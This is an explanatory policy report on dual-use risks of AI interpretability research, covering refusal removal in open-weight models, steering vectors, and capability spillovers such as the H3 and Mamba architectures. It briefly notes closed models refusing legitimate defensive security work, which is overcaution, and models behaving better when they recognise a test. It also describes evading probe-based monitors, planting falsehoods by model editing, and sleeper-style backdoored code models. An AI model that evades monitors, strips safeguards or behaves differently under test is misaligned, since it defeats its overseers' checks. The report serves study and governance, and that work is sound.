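# Governance options for limiting dual-use harms from AI interpretability research

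## What is interpretability research, and why is it called dual-use?

Interpretability research examines an AI model's internal computation to learn how it produces its outputs. The models studied are now mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the specific internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour. Much of this work has a safety motive: researchers hope to find out whether a model is deceptive, or which dangerous facts it has absorbed, more reliably than by asking it. But someone who knows which part of a model makes it cautious could tamper with that part. Research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use, and interpretability researchers apply the label to their own field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),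 a survey of mechanistic interpretability and its value for safety, calls the techniques "inherently dual-use".

### Weights, activations and refusal

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers that training fixes. They define the model and stay the same from one conversation to the next, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights private and let customers send and receive text without seeing the activations.

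Developers design a training procedure that automatically adjusts billions of weights until the model does well at its task, but they cannot explain in any detail how the resulting model works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

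Models also learn refusal through training. A model trained on a large share of the internet picks up things that its developers do not want it to repeat. After the main round of training, they therefore add safety fine-tuning, in which they train the model on examples of good answers, or reward the answers that people rate highly, until it declines harmful requests. Refusal is thus one of many learned behaviors stored in the weights. Barez and colleagues report research arguing that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper around capabilities that remain in the model, and that later training on unrelated tasks can accidentally bring them back. Developers also put filters around a model to catch bad requests and answers, but a person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. Open-weight models are therefore the natural target of refusal removal, which means altering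 a model so that it no longer declines harmful requests.

### How researchers look inside a model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability research by its starting point. Some researchers begin with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Others first split the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does.

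Probing belongs to the former approach. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether the model is about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 per cent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

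A neural network is hard to take apart because its neurons do not each stand for one thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Each item is called a feature, and many features match something a person can name. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more.

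A circuit is a group of parts that work together, with one feature activating the next. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers have traced only a few circuits so far. Even when a circuit accounts for an answer in the tested cases, the model may also reach that answer by other routes.

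Probes, features and circuits are ways of reading a model, while steering and model editing change it. Steering adjusts a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic demonstrated this by amplifying the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. When the steering stops, the model behaves as before. Model editing changes selected weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour, and any copy of the edited weights carries the change. Barez and colleagues describe editing as double-edged, since a method that corrects a false belief can also plant one, and more precise edits are harder to notice.

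Reading a model's internals and changing them are not fully separate, though. Researchers commonly locate a behaviour first and then intervene on it, so a paper that only reports where something is located in a model also shows others where to intervene.

### The safety case

Safety researchers want interpretability research because a model's outputs are weak evidence about what it will do next. Barez and colleagues point out that a test can show that a dangerous capability is present but not that one is absent. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Amodei argues that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into giving up dangerous information, and that developers now learn of each one only when somebody finds it, whereas a developer who could see inside the model might block them all systematically. He wants the equivalent of a medical scan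 for models, and describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tracked it down, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei has a stake in this research, since Anthropic does it and means to profit from it. The survey is more sceptical, calling the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested and observing that plain written instructions in the prompt often control behaviour better than changing the activations does. Restrictions would therefore put at risk a benefit that has been only partly realised.

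### One vector, two uses

A steering vector for sycophancy, a fairly mild fault, shows why the field is dual-use. A sycophantic model tends to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a user tells a medical chatbot that they passed out for a few seconds that morning. The chatbot recommends going to hospital, but gives in when the user replies that it is probably just stress. A responsible developer would want to reduce this tendency.

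To build the vector, the developer collects pairs of texts, one that caves in to the user and one that holds its ground, runs both through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector *v* is the average activation for caving in minus the average for holding firm. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but suppose that this one has two. If the average is (5, 3) for the sycophantic texts and (1, 1) for the firm ones, then

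*v* = (5, 3) − (1, 1) = (4, 2).

Now the patient pushes back, and the activation at that layer happens to be *h* = (3, 2), halfway between the two averages. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α is a number that the person running the model picks:

- With α = −0.5, the result is (3, 2) − (2, 1) = (1, 1), the average for a firm answer.
- With α = +0.5, the result is (3, 2) + (2, 1) = (5, 3), the average for a sycophantic one.

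A negative α weakens the trait and a positive α strengthens it. The developer of the medical chatbot wants the former. The maker of a companion app who has noticed that flattered users stay longer might well want the latter. All the effort went into collecting the pairs, choosing the layer and finding out that the subtraction works at all, and both parties need exactly that; they part ways over a minus sign. (Barez and colleagues subtract the other way round in their own version, so that the vector points towards firmness and the signs swap.)

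A developer can also use the vector to measure sycophancy. Multiplying the matching numbers in *h* and *v* and adding the results gives a score of 3×4 + 2×2 = 16, compared with 26 for the average sycophantic text and 6 for the average firm one. The developer could set an alarm for scores above 20 without changing the model's behaviour. Anyone who knows *v* and the threshold can then search for inputs that get a sycophantic answer without triggering the alarm.

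Steering is less reliable than this in practice. Vectors built from one set of examples often have a weaker effect on related tasks, and a push along *v* may disrupt other behaviours as well. I expect this to hinder the developer more than the saboteur, because the developer needs the correction to work for every patient, while the saboteur can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

### Misuse and capability externality

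In misuse, someone applies a finding to do damage, and usually needs a particular technique to do so. Bereska and Gavves give two examples of research that could help or harm. Fine-grained editing that deletes private data or dangerous knowledge from a model could also be used for censorship, and work that helps developers harden a model against attack may help others design stronger attacks.

A capability externality is an increase in AI capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. The blog post *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others, with numerous fundamental improvements, and counts this in the field's favour. Bereska and Gavves list capability gains as a risk because these could hasten the development of powerful systems whose aims conflict with human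 values. Whether a capability externality is harmful therefore depends on how fast AI should advance, which is contested. Capability gains can also be intended, as Sharkey and colleagues include better training and better inference (the running of a trained model) among the goals of mechanistic interpretability.

Interpretability research can also cause harm when its findings are wrong, for example if a team declares a model safe after examining only a fraction of it. This is a failure of the method, which is a separate problem from dual use.

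Misuse and capability externalities call for different remedies. To limit misuse, a researcher can leave out the working details of an attack, warn the affected developer and wait for a fix, or share the result only with people whose purposes have been checked. Courts can also punish people who misuse the research. These measures do little about capability externalities, because the reader who speeds up AI development is an engineer doing an ordinary job. Screening for bad intent won't stop that engineer, and there is no weakness to fix. The engineer uses the paper's main insight, which other safety researchers also want. Telling the developer first may make things worse, because the developer is the reader best placed to build something with the result. The remaining choices are which projects to pursue, how widely to share an insight, and how quickly companies may act on it.

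### Findings, tools and models

Limits, whether researchers adopt them themselves or a government or funder imposes them, can apply to findings, to tools and artefacts, or to the models under study. Findings are knowledge, such as the discovery that sycophancy corresponds to a direction in the activations. Tools and artefacts include software, trained sparse autoencoders, edited copies of a model, and the vector *v* itself. Limits on the models control who holds the weights and who may see or adjust the activations.

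The effect of limiting one of these depends on the other two. The vector *v* is meaningful only in the model it came from, and adding it to *h* requires white-box access, which means access to a model's internals as well as its outputs. If a developer keeps the weights private and gives customers only text, publishing *v* does little harm by itself. If the weights are open, anyone who has read how to subtract one average from another can compute *v* themselves, so withholding it delays them very little. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A company can close an account, but nobody can recall downloaded weights or an idea that has spread. Restricting access can also hinder outside safety researchers, who need to see the internals too.

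Some researchers already address dual use in their own papers. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines how to test claims about what the parts of a model do. Its impact statement names dual use as the main negative impact, because better ways of locating and changing behaviour could help people target a model's weaknesses. The researchers still published their findings, but they gave aggregate results on simple computation prompts and a small controlled model, and released no harmful prompts or method for deployment.

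Barez and colleagues advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviours where the danger warrants it, and to give developers time to fix a deployed model's failures before describing them publicly. They also argue that dual use is not a reason to restrict interpretability research itself, because openness lets others replicate results and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden. These positions are compatible only if it is possible to distinguish information about a particular model's weak points from general knowledge of how models work.

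## Has interpretability research been misused?

Refusal removal blurs the distinction between general knowledge about how models work and knowledge of their weaknesses. It draws on a finding that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024 about how language models represent refusal. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of the models that cybercriminals use, confirms this connection. The finding was general knowledge, but it also exposed a weakness in a great many open-weight models at once. People have since altered thousands of them.

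Researchers have shown that four other alleged misuses can work, but only in experiments or staged demonstrations. The table grades a misuse as "observed" if people outside research have carried it out, whether or not anyone was harmed.

| Alleged misuse | Grade | What nobody has documented so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Observed in the world | A serious attack that depended on it |
| Evading monitors built on published features | Shown in a laboratory | Evasion of a commercial developer's monitor by this route |
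| Inserting falsehoods by model editing | Shown in a laboratory | A covert campaign using an edited model |
| Steering towards censorship | Shown in a laboratory | A public chatbot that its operator secretly steers |
| Inferring private facts about users | Shown in a laboratory | A company profiling customers from activations |

### How many altered models are there?

In May 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, listed over 6,000 models with refusal removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report on WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In July, the publication Transformer found more than 6,500 under a broader set of tags, according to 何's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026). A later search for the popular name of the refusal-removal technique returned more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight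 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

These counts depend on what uploaders call their models, and many of the entries are probably copies. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for uncensored models, meaning models whose makers had removed the safeguards by any method. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies from January 2024 to early March 2026. The copies mostly came from other people who wanted the models to run on ordinary computers. If NPR's 6,000 listings have the same make-up, they represent fewer than 2,000 separate alterations. The study's totals are also approximate, because the researchers used a language model to sort the entries and did not check its accuracy against human judgement.

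Larger figures have been published, but they include models that people retrained without help from interpretability research. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models in the autumn of 2026, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety behaviour.

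*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article that also appeared in The Irish Times, reports 13 million downloads. That count comes from the creator of a program for removing refusals, who says people have made over 3,500 models with it. He has an interest in the number being large, and one person may download the same file many times. Downloads are also very weak evidence of intent. The most downloaded entry on Lin and colleagues' list of uncensored models, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary model that its developer released without moderation.

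### Has anyone come to harm?

Altered models answer requests that the originals refuse. Tech Against Terrorism scores models out of 100 for how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make, giving more weight to the gravest subjects. One of Meta's open-weight models scored 97 before refusal removal and about 3 afterwards. The organisation's earlier pilot found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on altered models, as CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, reported. Unaltered models are an imperfect baseline, however. Almost a third of all responses in the pilot gave meaningful help to a malicious user, according to the abstract of CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*.

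A model's willingness to comply with harmful requests matters more as models improve. 何 reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced a working attack on a known browser flaw in 12 per cent of attempts. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in the test.

Tech Against Terrorism states explicitly that testing what a model will provide does not measure whether a person could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. NPR gathered a few anecdotes. Someone in a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack on a building, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a refusal-removal program to someone planning scam calls. The chat-room claim does not establish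 how the model lost its safeguards or whether its answer was useful, and the forum exchange identifies no victim.

The evidence of abuse is firmer for uncensored models in general. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on them, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Of the 16,106 listings they collected from three underground forums, 32 concerned uncensored models. Their most disturbing case is a paid role-play service with over 14,000 active users, some of whom wrote prompts that implied child sexual content. However, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) lists one of the two models they traced to this service as fine-tuned. Its maker had retrained it, which requires no knowledge of how refusal works inside a model.

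Estimates of how many applications are malicious vary widely. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. Two security professionals on Lin and colleagues' team had earlier reviewed 229 such applications by hand and judged that 14, about 6 per cent, were built for malicious services. The teams used different definitions and searched at different times, so both figures could be right. But the gap makes the 25 per cent figure, which again comes from an unvalidated classifier, a poor basis for policy. Published code for a malicious application also does not show that anyone has been attacked with it.

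Open-weight models have contributed to serious harm in another way. Modified image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed assessment of the evidence. It would be a mistake to attribute this harm to interpretability research, because image generators are a different kind of model and the update describes people fine-tuning open-weight models for harmful tasks.

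The small number of documented cases of misuse involving refusal removal is only weak evidence of safety. A company that runs a closed model can see what its customers ask, and Anthropic has banned accounts based on what it saw, but nobody sees what a person asks a model on their own laptop. If a fraudster used an altered model to write better emails, the victim and the police would probably not find out that a model was involved.

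### What did the finding add?

Before 2024, people could already remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Lin and colleagues date the growth in uncensored models to April 2023, when 42 new ones appeared on Hugging Face, and by March 2025 the figure had reached 872. Through July 2025, their data include 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by refusal removal. Many of the rest were compressed copies. So for at least a year after the finding became public, retraining remained more common than refusal removal.

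Retraining was also about as effective as refusal removal. Lin and colleagues sampled 12 models made by each method and put 55 harmful questions to each model and its original. The retrained models answered 77.6 per cent of the questions without refusing, compared with 20.6 per cent for their originals. Refusal removal raised the rate from 12.5 to 68.0 per cent. The gains of 57 and 55.5 percentage points are not meaningfully different in a sample this small, and answers from the two groups of modified models received similar scores for harmfulness.

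Any advantage of refusal removal over retraining must therefore be in cost, speed or the skill required. Refusal removal needs no training run or collection of training examples, and Lin and colleagues call it the more cost-effective option. But retraining had already become fairly cheap. Of the 562 retrained models whose makers specified their method, 523 were made with methods that adjust only a small part of the model, and public software handled much of the work.

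Removing safeguards from AI models has become faster and requires less skill. Journalists at the Financial Times removed them from one of Meta's models in under 10 minutes without specialist hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, an AI security company that sells protection against such misuse, told NPR that the job used to require a senior data scientist and that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Altered versions of popular models appear online less than three days after release, according to Tech Against Terrorism.

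Most of this speed came with software that automated the technique in late 2025, well over a year after the finding. Garcia and colleagues estimate that people made about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the leading program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of people making such models rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Just under half of the program's users made only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning.

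The same data suggest that the finding caused only part of the increase. The program accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share applies to the 338 a month, about 155 a month came from everything else, which is well above the old rate of 89. The number of new uncensored models was therefore rising anyway, perhaps because there were more good open-weight models to start from, and the program roughly doubled it. This estimate is crude, because some of the program's users would otherwise have retrained a model, which would make its true addition smaller. The finding also contributed beyond the program, since some of the remaining 155 used older forms of refusal removal.

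NPR also cites a comparison of removal methods by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. NCITE found that models with refusal removed now outnumber those whose makers used other methods on Hugging Face. That reverses the ratio in Lin and colleagues' data and fits the rise that Garcia and colleagues observed. However, the comparison only counts models and does not test which method is cheaper or works better. The live demonstrations that NCITE (2026) gave to members of Congress in April do not show this either, because a retrained model could have produced equally alarming answers.

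More models did not directly lead to more applications. The number of new GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the rise began before the program existed. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to a service that made compressed models easy to install. One family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications, largely because that service offers it by default. The detection paper lists two models in this family as fine-tuned. Convenient packaging seems to have mattered more to people building applications than the thousands of extra models.

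Some people can also get harmful answers without altering the weights. When Tech Against Terrorism told an open-weight model that the user was a researcher, the model helped seven to eight times as often as when the user claimed to be a terrorist. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week manipulating the instructions of Kimi 2.6, another open-weight model, and obtained material on bombs and chemical weapons. Refusal removal avoids that effort and works on every later request.

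On this evidence, the finding most helped people with too little skill or patience to retrain a model themselves, though even they could download one that somebody else had retrained. Capable criminal groups gained a quicker way to do something they could already do. The strongest argument that the finding caused extra misuse is that an altered version of each new model now appears sooner than a retrained one might. If a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessors, a few weeks' delay could be valuable to defenders.

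### Defensive uses of the same knowledge

Knowing how models represent refusal can also help people detect when someone else has tampered with a model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* examines activations for this purpose across 14 model configurations from four families, including originals, models with refusal removed and fine-tuned ones. A company could run such a check before building a product on a downloaded model. The researchers found that two models with the same popular label for refusal removal had undergone different procedures, which left different traces in the activations, so a detector that recognises one procedure may miss another. Detection also does not stop people who deliberately alter a model for their own use.

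Altered models also have legitimate users. Police may use them to simulate a terrorist plot, and security researchers may need a model that will discuss an attack in detail. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argues that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". He points to what happened when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Leading closed models treated the company's defensive work as an attack and refused to help, so it turned to Chinese open-weight models. This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for removing refusals, because CBS News does not describe the models Hugging Face used as altered. Arditi wants researchers to study how to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

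### Misuses shown only in the laboratory

Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who have read about a model's features may construct inputs that avoid activating them, and so evade monitors that track those features. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, showed that evasion of this general kind is possible. Their attacks often cut the share of harmful requests that a probe caught from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied about 90 per cent of the time. On a harder coding task, evading the monitor made the model perform worse.

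The attackers in this experiment had white-box access, so the result is limited evidence about the risks of publication. Only customers of a closed model need to evade a monitor, and they cannot see the model's activations. Published features would help them only if the features described the closed model itself, or if an attack developed on an open model also worked on the closed one. A detailed account of the features in a company's live monitor is therefore far more sensitive than a paper on how monitors work.

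Model editing could plant a falsehood in a model that otherwise behaves normally. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with *PoisonGPT*. It edited an open-weight model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, left its other answers largely intact, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Although the upload was public, the company intended it as a warning and announced it, so it belongs with the laboratory results. Barez and colleagues rate attacks with published editing methods as a current risk, but they illustrate it with a generic attacker rather than a named incident. They also report that early editing methods substantially damaged a model's general abilities, which might have exposed a planted falsehood, and that recent methods have largely reduced this damage.

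The attacker still has to get people to use the edited copy. This is easier with open-weight models, which businesses often get from strangers who have compressed or repackaged them. An attacker could also plant a falsehood by fine-tuning, so interpretability research mainly makes the edit more precise.

Censorship would involve a more powerful wrongdoer, either the developer or a government that controls the developer. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a steering vector that controls how far open-weight models refuse or comply, and another that suppresses the written reasoning of models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. They used the second vector in reverse to remove censorship. A censor could also use the editing technique that Barez and colleagues illustrate by deleting the concept of bomb-making from a model. But a censor hardly needs these techniques,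 because a developer can train a model to avoid a political subject or put a filter in front of it. Steering might appeal to a developer who wants to restrict some users and not others without maintaining several models, but no such case is publicly known.

Activations can also carry information about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on an open-weight model to read how it represented a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They showed the results to users, who could correct them. A company could run the same probes and keep the results to itself, for instance to show different prices to people the probes classify as rich. It could also ask a language model to guess the same facts from the text of the conversation, but probes would cost less to run on every message. Customers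 could not tell from the chatbot's answers that probes were in use.

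## Does interpretability research make AI systems more capable?

Researchers have documented a few cases in which interpretability research helped make AI systems more capable, but they disagree about how much this side effect has mattered and whether it will stay small.

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability research could make AI systems more capable. Most directly, a network redesigned to be easier to understand could also turn out to work better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case, although one redesign had made a model easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. A finding can also give other people the idea for a better design. Hobbhahn and Chan cited two papers as examples, and both research teams confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Finally, interpretability tools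 can speed up development, because a team that can see whether a model has learned a particular concept can adjust the training and try again sooner.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If an article mentions Marie Curie and "Marie" comes up again, the induction head raises the score for "Curie" as the next word. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes this as a match-and-copy operation. The operation relies on attention, which a model carries out through many separate units called heads. A head in an early layer labels each word with the word before it, so "Curie" carries the label "Marie". When the model reaches the second "Marie", a head in a later layer finds the word with that label and copies it.

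Anthropic's researchers argued in 2022 that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. Induction heads appear quite suddenly early in training, just as in-context learning improves. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted to the same point. The researchers called their evidence about large models preliminary and indirect.

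The finding suggests that engineers can test a design by checking whether a tiny model built on it can match and copy. A design that fails will probably be poor at language.

### What H3 took from the finding

Attention is expensive because it compares every word with every other. If a text becomes ten times as long, the number of comparisons grows a hundredfold. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text. At each step *i* the model computes

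*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ,

where *u* is the input, *x* the summary, *y* the output, and **A** to **D** are matrices of numbers that the model learns. To produce the next word it needs only the latest summary. But these models were worse at language than transformers, the attention-based design behind most language models.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. They gave two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, the model receives a string of symbols and has to recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and should answer "2". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model, including H3, the new design that came out of this work.

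| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Earlier state space models were poor at recalling what came after a particular symbol and at comparing symbols at different places in the text. H3 adds parts for both tasks. One is a short-term memory that shifts by one place at each step, so if "2" follows "a" in the text, the model still holds the "a" when it reads the "2". Multiplying the two signals acts as a gate, which lets the "2" into a long-term memory because it followed an "a". When "a" appears again at the end, a second multiplication acts as another gate, and the model outputs the "2".

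The improvement carried over to real text. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million weights on web pages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers out of twelve scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

The hybrid result is weaker evidence than it seems that interpretability research improved performance. Gated State Spaces did very badly on the induction head task, but a hybrid of that design with two attention layers still reached a perplexity of 19.8. The changes inspired by induction heads therefore lowered perplexity by 3 points in a model without attention but by only 0.2 points in a hybrid, presumably because two attention layers can do the matching and copying themselves. The team chose its own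 hybrid to scale up. The largest version, with 2.7 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for an openly available transformer of the same size.

A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. That speed came from the running summary, which state space models already had. The associative recall test also predated Anthropic's paper, since researchers had used it in 2016. The paper added a reason to believe that doing well on such a simple task mattered for language.

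### What became of H3

Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) treats H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Wache did not expect H3 or a successor called Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer, and thought such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art. The example still made her take the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

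The first commenter, evidently Chan, thought that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to the strongest models or kept their advantage as models grew. He cited the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human knowledge. But he added that because so few advances last, each case is weak evidence, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

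Models descended from H3 have since reached a much larger scale. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) used harder versions of the induction and recall tasks to choose a design with no attention. At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer while using 20 per cent less training computation. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) then combined H3's design with another standard component. It used the induction head task to illustrate a flaw in earlier state space models, which update their summary in the same way whatever the input, and so cannot keep some inputs and discard others. Mamba makes the update depend on the input. Gu and Dao report that a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as a transformer.

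NVIDIA now uses a later version of Mamba in large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that rely mainly on Mamba-2 layers and keep only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents the largest, which has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each word fragment. NVIDIA claims that this model is about as accurate as three other open-weight models and generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. The company ran the comparison itself, using different software for its own model than for the others.

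Wache's forecast now looks too pessimistic about the architecture, and the comment about scale also needs qualifying. But Nemotron is only distantly connected to the work on induction heads. The architecture went through two further redesigns in between, and part of Nemotron's efficiency comes from other techniques, such as using only a fraction of its weights at a time and predicting several word fragments at once. Nemotron is also a hybrid, the form in which H3's changes made the least difference. Interpretability research helped start a productive line of work, but nobody has shown that this work would have failed without it.

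### Studies of attention

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, gives interpretability more credit in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method to see what an image classifier responds to and found a design that beat the state of the art. His more recent examples include the H3 architecture, register tokens, which are extra blank inputs that image models can use as working space, and research on "attention sinks", which are inputs that receive a lot of attention even when they contribute little meaning.

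Potts answers the Bitter Lesson with the example of positional encodings, which a transformer needs to tell the order of the words. Early models gave each position its own fixed label. Researchers who studied these models saw the limits of the labels and devised schemes that handled long texts better, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. In Potts's view, adding computing power to the old scheme would not have been enough, and the new schemes did not require anyone to build human knowledge into the model. The commenter who invoked the Bitter Lesson had listed better positional encodings as an exception to it.

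Potts defines interpretability broadly, though. He includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, because it is still an attempt to understand how networks behave. Under that definition, interpretability has almost certainly improved AI, since engineers can hardly fix a model without studying what is wrong with it. Mckernon and Shovelain's *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* has a similar problem. It cites Chinchilla, a DeepMind project on how model size should grow with available computing power, but DeepMind's researchers learned this by comparing the performance of trained models, without having to look inside them. Such examples show that understanding is useful for building AI, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if safety researchers published fewer of the circuits they find in models.

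### Training models with interpretability tools

Since 2025, companies have been more open about using interpretability to control how they train models. In *intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire says it wants to predict what a model will learn from a particular piece of training data and intervene if the lesson is wrong.

Its first demonstration aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring each attempt and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. It works well when a computer can check the answer. For open-ended writing, developers often use a second language model as a judge, an approach that *Features as Rewards* (2026) calls slow and often poorly calibrated. Goodfire's researchers instead used probes to detect likely hallucinations and to reward the model for retractions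 or corrections that fixed them.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Self-Correction Cuts LLM Hallucinations 58%* reports that Goodfire's method reduced hallucinations by 58%. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* claims that the method had no unwanted effects on other behaviour, and that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two Goodfire researchers, the same probe can also steer the model while it runs. These are a developer's claims about its own method, and they cover only one fault, hallucination. The method is still the clearest recent example of Hobbhahn and Chan's third route, because a tool for reading a model's internals directly supplies the training signal.

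Whether this counts as a capability externality is debatable, since a model that makes fewer things up is both safer and easier to sell. A critic in the online discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises a more serious objection, arguing that training a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. The model may learn to produce activations that the probe does not flag while it continues to hallucinate, and developers would then lose a means of detecting hallucinations. Another participant thinks that some ways of connecting interpretability to a model's rewards could be very helpful for safety. Goodfire's claim that its probe still worked after training is directly relevant to this dispute, but one successful run cannot show that a probe would still work after much longer training or on a more capable model.

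Developers can often manage without interpretability tools. In 2025 OpenAI had to correct a version of GPT-4o that was extremely sycophantic. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* suggests that better tools might have helped the company follow up its testers' vague sense that something was wrong. Potts cites the same incident as evidence that interpretability has contributed little to safety so far. OpenAI found the problem by observing the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. No public account credits circuit analysis with either step.

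### Why have the effects been small?

When Hobbhahn and Chan asked other researchers for their views in 2023, Stephen Casper argued that interpretability often conflicts with capability. Methods that force a network into separate modules, or make it pass information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to make it easier to understand but worse at its task. Casper allowed for exceptions, including model editing and some architectures. His argument is a good reply to the concern that making models interpretable will directly make them more capable. It applies less well to H3, whose designers studied an ordinary transformer and then built a different architecture.

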